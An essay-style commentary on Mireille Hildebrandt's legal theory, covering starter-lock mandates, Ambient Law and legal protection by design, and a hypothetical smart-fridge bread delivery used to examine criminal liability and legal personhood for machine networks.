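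The American mandate does much better on Hildebrandt's test of democracy than on her test of the rule of law. Elected legislators passed it, and more than 3,000 people and organisations sent comments to NHTSA. According to Dallas Express' *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired*, the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to block its funding in January 2026. CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on* reports that a bill to repeal it was still in committee. But none of this gives a stranded driver a way to contest a reading. The mandate also allows systems that infer impairment from a driver's performance, such as eye movements or swerving. Such a system would be more like a risk score than a direct measurement of alcohol is.

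European Union law has stayed closer to the first car. The General Safety Regulation of 2019 has required all new cars since July 2024 to have intelligent speed assistance, which alerts the driver to speeding or pushes back through the accelerator. The driver can override it. In 2008, Hildebrandt had suggested a system much like this, with a pedal that becomes harder to press above the speed limit. For alcohol, the regulation only requires that cars allow an interlock to be fitted.

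### Ambient Law

Hildebrandt's remedy, as for profiling, is Ambient Law, which builds legal protection into the technology. The car example shows why better statutes alone would not be enough. An insurer might class Paul as a risky driver from the way he brakes. Hildebrandt wanted to extend his legal right of access from his own data to the group profiles that others might apply to him. But a profile may change continually inside a system he cannot inspect. She warns that such rights are "just paper dragons" without the technical means to use them.

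She discusses two kinds of tool, the first being privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people hide their personal data or trace where it goes. In Paul's car, such a tool might keep the braking data from leaving the vehicle, but he would still not know what the insurer could infer from other people's braking. Transparency-enhancing technologies would give him access to the profiles, so that he could see which group the insurer had put him in and dispute the result. Hildebrandt recognised that this would be a major challenge for an industry that depended on monitoring people and adapting to them automatically.

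A starter lock must do more than enforce a rule to count as Ambient Law. One reviewer of Hildebrandt's article asked whether she meant something like tracking devices for suspects awaiting trial. She answered that such devices merely implement a written rule, while she wanted protection against the technology itself. Her model is the *Rechtsstaat* of continental law, in which citizens use the authority of the state, through its courts, to resist the state. A technology that enforces rules should likewise include the means to contest its own application, and its use should have democratic approval. A starter lock would come closer if it showed the driver its reading and kept a record that he could take to court.

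By 2011 Hildebrandt was calling the idea "legal protection by design". In *Legal Protection by Design: Objections and Refutations*, published that year, she addressed three objections. Her general reply was that they misconstrue Ambient Law and overlook that law already has a technological form, in writing and print.

The first objection is that law should be technology-neutral, because rules about particular devices date quickly and can distort competition. Hildebrandt and Tielemans (2013) replied that neutral law sometimes needs technology-specific rules to compensate for a new technology's effects on existing rights. For Hildebrandt, neutrality means that people should not lose the substance of a right merely because technology has changed. One of the paper's examples was the EU's 2009 directive on cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's device.

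Other critics might see Ambient Law as command and control, with a legislature dictating designs when it could work with industry. That criticism does not fit well with Hildebrandt's earlier proposals, in which lawyers, computer scientists and engineers develop the tools together and the public has a say. However, it will usually still take a legislature to make reluctant companies install them.

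The most serious objection to Ambient Law is that it is just another name for enforcement by technology. Hildebrandt insists that the two differ in *Legal Protection by Design*, a later account of the idea. She agrees with Brownsword that people must be able to disobey a law, and holds that a rule they cannot disobey is "not law but discipline or administration". Legal protection by design should therefore keep systems open to testing and their decisions open to challenge. She points to the duty of data protection by design in Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and to the human oversight and record-keeping requirements in the AI Act, which was still a proposal when she wrote.

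Her point about print shows that law can change its medium, as it did when societies moved from unwritten to written law, but not that software can preserve what she values in text. A judge can reinterpret an old statute when a case like Paul's comes up, whereas a program applies its threshold until someone changes it.

Gutwirth, De Hert and De Sutter (2008) made a related criticism in *The trouble with technology regulation from a legal perspective*, published in the same volume as *A Vision of Ambient Law*. They attacked Lessig's hope for an "optimal mix" of law, technology, social norms and markets. They argued that these have different aims and ways of working, so it is a mistake to treat law as one more "modality of regulation". Doing so misses what lawyers do when they make law, especially in the lower courts. Hildebrandt can accept much of this, since she also distances herself from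 Lessig's scheme and tries to preserve the work of the courts by insisting on contestation. But her concept of normativity covers both statutes and starter locks, which makes the same mistake easy to make. She avoids it only by reintroducing the differences between them at each step.

*Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection* addresses the rigidity of programs by favouring software that keeps the parameters of a decision separate from the code, so that users can inspect and change them. This would work well for a privacy tool, where the user mainly decides about her own protection, but not for the alcohol lock, because a drunk driver could raise the limit.

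## A fatal bread delivery: criminal liability when machines act together

Hildebrandt closes her article on criminal liability with a case in which someone dies and nobody can say which device caused the death, unlike the case of Paul's car, where everyone knows that the starter lock kept it in the drive.

A fridge signals to a toaster that there is no bread left. The toaster signals that its owner will want toast at seven the next morning, and the system orders her favourite loaf from the supermarket that can deliver it in time at the best price. But the loaf goes to the house next door, where the neighbour has been working until three in the morning on a moral philosophy paper. His own smart home usually has bread delivered at about this time, so he assumes the loaf is his and eats some, but it contains an ingredient to which he is fatally allergic.

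The order clearly counts as an action in contract law, because it commits the owner to pay the supermarket. In criminal law it counts only if it has a relevant connection with the death. The owner knew nothing about the delivery, and the victim was the only person who made a decision that night.

### Where the trail ends

Hildebrandt expects readers to object that such a mix-up could happen without a smart fridge. If the owner had looked in the fridge herself, ordered the bread by telephone and gone to bed, either she gave the wrong house number or the supermarket made a mistake, and an investigator could probably find out which. If the owner knew about the allergy, she might face a charge of culpable homicide, or of murder if she had a motive. If she ordered online and a bug in the web server mixed up the addresses, there are more steps to trace, but the cause is still one faulty program.

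In the hardest version, the fridges in the street exchange data, and the owner's fridge holds a record of the neighbour's allergy. Once the delivery registered next door, the system could have sounded an alarm or locked the fridge containing the loaf, but it did neither. Yet each device may have worked as its maker intended. One stored the allergy record, another logged the delivery, and a third could have sounded the alarm, but nothing connected the three.

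Hildebrandt treats this as a case of distributed intelligence, so the failure to warn may belong to the network as a whole rather than to any single part. She compares looking for the guilty device to looking for the part of a brain that "caused" a crime.

The comparison with a brain leaves out the designers. If a company chose to let fridges share medical data without making any of them responsible for warnings, a court could blame the company. To rule this out, Hildebrandt needs a network that learned its behaviour in ways its designers could not predict. She has such networks in mind when she discusses multi-agent systems, in which many interacting programs can produce solutions that even their engineers cannot explain. She argues that the harm these systems do is not an ordinary side effect, because their designers wanted them to come up with things nobody had planned.

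### Paying for a death and being guilty of it

Lawyers already know how to deal with causes that nobody can trace. Hildebrandt mentions a lifelong smoker who was also exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. Statistics can show how much smoking and asbestos each raised his risk, but not which caused his tumour. Civil courts have often solved such problems by shifting the burden of proof, for example by requiring the employer to show that asbestos was not to blame. Product liability similarly makes a manufacturer pay for the harm a defective product causes.

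Hildebrandt thinks this is not enough for the bread case. Such rules assign risk, and they work because a civil court mainly has to decide who pays. Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, could also get compensation for the neighbour's family. But when a criminal court convicts someone, it also declares that they did wrong and deserve blame. In her view, convicting someone without establishing this would violate the presumption of innocence. She also warns against leaving such deaths to civil law alone, because any company that could afford the damages would then be free to sell the technology.

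Her objection is convincing for homicide, but less so for minor offences. English courts have long convicted shopkeepers of selling unfit food without proof of fault. But the fines in such cases express little censure and would be an odd response to a death.

Hildebrandt asks whether proactive computing excuses the people in the network, since they were unaware of what it was doing, and whether the network itself could be tried for the death. If the people have an excuse and the network cannot be tried, nobody is accountable. She concludes that society should think twice before building an infrastructure with such consequences.

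The decision to build the system may also be the best place to look for a guilty person. Suppose, with invented figures, that smart homes order a million loaves a day and one in 100,000 goes to the wrong door. The company can predict about ten wrong deliveries a day, though not which households will get them, and it can know that some people have fatal allergies. An executive who knew this and rejected a cheap warning system might well be criminally negligent, even if she had never heard of this neighbour.

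Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, accepts that holding a human criminally liable can be an adequate answer when bad programming or testing caused a robot to malfunction, but only if someone can identify an individual who was reckless or negligent. In the street of fridges, every manufacturer may have tested its own product properly, while nobody had the job of testing them together.

### Stalder's objection

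Hildebrandt might have created the problem herself by adopting Latour's word "actant" for both people and things. She quotes the media theorist Felix Stalder, who made this criticism in a review of Latour. Stalder argued that if acting only means having some effect, then intention and responsibility spread equally along the whole chain of humans and machines. He thought this was a powerful way to analyse events but politically dangerous, because responsibility could vanish altogether.

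Hildebrandt replies that an effect counts as an action only if it makes a difference to the issue at stake. Here the issue is the neighbour's death, so delivering the loaf to the wrong address or wrongfully failing to stop him from eating it may count, but the toaster's prediction about breakfast probably does not. Several nodes in the network, human or not, may be liable for the death.

This shortens the list of suspects but doesn't settle who is to blame. The baker also made a difference to the death by putting the ingredient in the loaf, and so did the neighbour by not reading the label. Ruling them out requires the judgement that neither did anything wrong, which we cannot express with the word "actant". Hildebrandt makes this kind of judgement separately when she calls the failure to warn "wrongful".

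Lawyers usually narrow down the causes of an accident by asking what was reasonably foreseeable. In *Bridging the Accountability Gap*, Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle (2010) imagine someone who breaks a friend's bicycle. The friend walks to the supermarket, and a car hits him. He would not have been there if he still had his bicycle, but a court would probably treat the collision as the relevant cause. They also cite the American lawyer Curtis Karnow, who argued in 1996 that this method would fail for networks of intelligent programs. Some of the programs' decisions, he argued, would cause harm that nobody could have foreseen, so asking about foreseeability would rule out every possible cause.

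Hildebrandt also suggests that anticipating the consequences of one's actions may be the best criterion for criminal liability. This seems right, but she thereby concedes much of Stalder's point, because a court then has to treat people, who can anticipate consequences, differently from a loaf of bread, which cannot.

### A defendant who can answer back

Hitting a fridge or locking it up would make no sense, and Hildebrandt explains why using the legal philosopher Antony Duff's view of punishment as communication. The court tells the offender that what he did was wrong, and it addresses him as someone who can understand this and respond. He must therefore be sensitive to censure, or he cannot learn from it as censure. He must also be able to stand trial and contest the charge, including the claim that the law covers what he did. Without that possibility, punishment turns into discipline.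 In her later chapter on artificial life forms, in de Mul's edited volume on Plessner, she credits Hegel with the related distinction between punishing a person and training a dog.

Consciousness alone would not make a machine fit for trial. Dogs are conscious, but Hildebrandt sees no sign that they can reflect on their actions as their own. To describe what is missing, Koops and colleagues distinguish between three kinds of agent:

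- An automatic agent follows a predefined procedure, like a toaster that switches off after two minutes.
- An autonomic agent can change its own program to reach a goal better. A fridge might rewrite its rules for ordering bread in order to waste less of it, and its designer could not fully predict the new rules.
- An autonomous agent sets its own goals and the rules it lives by. This takes self-consciousness, which no machine had in 2010.

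They admit that the boundaries can blur. An automatic program that uses random numbers may be as hard to predict as an autonomic one. Unpredictability therefore cannot be what makes an agent blameworthy, since dice are unpredictable too. In the 2011 volume, Hildebrandt used the distinction again in the title of her own chapter, *Autonomic and autonomous 'thinking': Preconditions for criminal accountability*.

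By 2014 she was using "autonomous" more broadly. Following the computer scientist Luc Steels, she applied it to any system that makes its own rules for regulating itself. That includes all living things, so she needed another way to distinguish the autonomy that criminal law presupposes. She found it in Plessner's account of plants, animals and humans.

According to Plessner, a plant has no centre. It responds to its surroundings without anything like a brain to unify its perceptions and control its movements. An animal with a central nervous system has a centre, from which it perceives and acts. It is aware of its body as its own but remains caught in the here and now, so a dog can be sad but cannot think about its sadness.

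Humans can also look at themselves from the position of another person, which Plessner called eccentric positionality. Hildebrandt illustrates this with a small child learning to talk. An adult points to the child and says "you are Charlotte", then points to herself and says "I am Mireille". At first the child copies the words and calls herself "you". She gets it right once she realises that she is "you" to the adult and "I" to herself. Hildebrandt thinks language lets people see themselves from another's position, and so consider how an action will look to others.

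Hildebrandt suggests that smart technologies might have no centre, which would make a network of fridges more like a plant than a dog. On Plessner's scale, the network would then be even further than a dog from criminal liability.

### Four conditions and a vote

Hildebrandt's chapter in de Mul's volume sets four conditions for holding an artificial life form criminally liable:

1. It must be identifiable as a unity of perception and action.
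2. The harm or danger must be attributable to its action.
3. It must have been able to foresee the harm when it acted.
4. It must be capable of double anticipation, so that it can anticipate how others will interpret its behaviour.

The bread network has trouble meeting the first condition. People replace their fridges and the programs change themselves, so by the time of the trial it might be impossible to tell whether the defendant is the same network that failed to give a warning. The network might meet the third condition in a limited sense, by calculating a high risk from the allergy record and the delivery log. But to meet the fourth, it would need something like Charlotte's ability to see herself as "you".

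It is unclear how a court would test for that ability. Hildebrandt considers the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal to treat a system as having beliefs and intentions whenever this helps to predict what it does. She doubts that Plessner would be satisfied with a machine that merely displayed intentions, but she recommends adopting Dennett's attitude as an experiment, to see whether the machine lives up to it. A court would learn less from such an experiment today than it would have in 2014, because a language model can produce a moving apology or a clever argument about the wording of a statute, and people still disagree about whether it has any self-awareness.

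Hildebrandt concludes from her conditions that a machine that could be guilty of a crime would be entitled to vote, because in a democracy people who are subject to criminal punishment are entitled to help decide what counts as a crime.

This does not quite follow from existing practice, since foreign visitors and many teenagers can be held criminally liable in countries where they cannot vote. Hildebrandt could answer that the visitor votes at home and the teenager will vote later, whereas a machine might be liable forever without ever being able to vote. But if someone copied the machine a thousand times, it would be hard to decide how many votes the copies should have, just as it is hard to identify the defendant.

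### Three stages of legal personhood

The law could grant a machine legal personhood long before the machine deserved the right to vote. Koops and colleagues point out that companies, trust funds and even ships already have legal personhood in some form. They ask whether personhood could close the accountability gap that opens when software operates at a growing distance from the people who use it, and they propose a three-stage strategy.

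In the short term, courts can stretch existing law by treating the fridge as its owner's tool, and her general wish to have bread in the house as the intention behind each order. The supermarket then has a valid contract, but the owner bears the risk of orders she could not foresee. Koops and colleagues thought this worked well enough for the software of 2010.

In the medium term, legislators might give some electronic agents limited personhood with strict liability. The fridge could keep a small commission on every order, and this money and an insurance policy would pay for damage. A public register would show who was behind the fridge. Karnow had already proposed a register of certified and insured programs, but Koops and colleagues note his warning that programs which keep changing their form are hard to identify. The register might therefore not work for these programs, which are the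 ones that make it necessary.

Full personhood would come only in the long term, if machines developed self-consciousness. Machines could then be guilty of crimes and claim what Koops and colleagues call "posthuman" rights. In their view, such self-consciousness, if it ever appears, will probably come from distributed networks and not from a robot that looks human.

The first two stages would compensate the neighbour's family but not identify anyone as guilty. To assign guilt, Koops and colleagues turn to some other legal subject capable of autonomous action, whether a human being, a company or a public body. This brings Hildebrandt close to the search for a responsible human that she had declined to rely on in 2007.

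Including companies on the list is also awkward, because a company has no self-consciousness either. The best defence of including them is probably that a company's directors can understand an accusation, answer it and change what the company does. A lawyer could also speak for the network of fridges, but would only be guessing why it acted as it did.

### Lower standards for machines

Other writers would hold machines legally responsible sooner. Koops and colleagues discuss the German philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2007 that lawyers should interpret the conditions for responsibility functionally. A machine that can learn from legal decisions, manage money and take out insurance can do much of what the law requires of a responsible party. Matthias even thought that punishing a machine could serve as retribution if it gave the victim adequate satisfaction. Koops and colleagues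 accept much of his case for contracts and damages but find his account of punishment unconvincing, because retribution does not depend on how a particular victim feels. Even if destroying the fridge satisfied the neighbour's family, that would not make the fridge guilty.

The legal sociologist Gunther Teubner went further in separating personhood from any inner life. He sees personhood as a way for society to cope with things it cannot predict. By treating something as a person, people can communicate with it and form expectations about it. Teubner begins with the rats of Autun, which a church court tried in 1522 for destroying the barley crop. In her chapter for de Mul, Hildebrandt objects that unpredictability does not create responsibility. When an animal causes damage on its own initiative, courts hold its owner responsible, and a volcano has no legal responsibility for the damage it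 causes. Teubner's theory suits contracts much better than crimes, since someone trading with a program mainly needs reliable expectations. He also allows for different degrees of personhood, so he could accept that a fridge can make contracts but cannot commit homicide.

Hildebrandt's standard does not exclude machines on principle, which answers one possible objection to it. If human decisions result from brain processes that nobody consciously controls, people resemble machines more than the law assumes. The law holds people responsible anyway, so excluding machines on principle would seem arbitrary. Hildebrandt also does not require a will that is free of causes. Koops and colleagues write that autonomous action might exist only as "a productive illusion" and still matter to the law. They require an agent that responds to an accusation by reflecting on what it did.

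The research project *Three Criminal Responsibility Paradigms for Artificial Intelligence Agency*, at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, examines whether AI agents could be deterred, like the self-interested, calculating person of economic theory, or educated to do less harm, like children. It leaves aside whether AI could ever become our moral equal. Hildebrandt dismissed deterrence in 2007 because machines did not learn from punishment. That reason is out of date, since developers now routinely train AI systems with rewards and penalties. But her distinction between punishment and discipline still applies, because a penalty in training may make a fridge more careful without giving it any chance to dispute the rule.

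In *The Rise of Machine Criminology*, Tacconelli wants to move the debate from who is liable to why intelligent systems behave criminally. In the bread case, such research could help engineers prevent similar deaths even if the courts never agreed on who was to blame.
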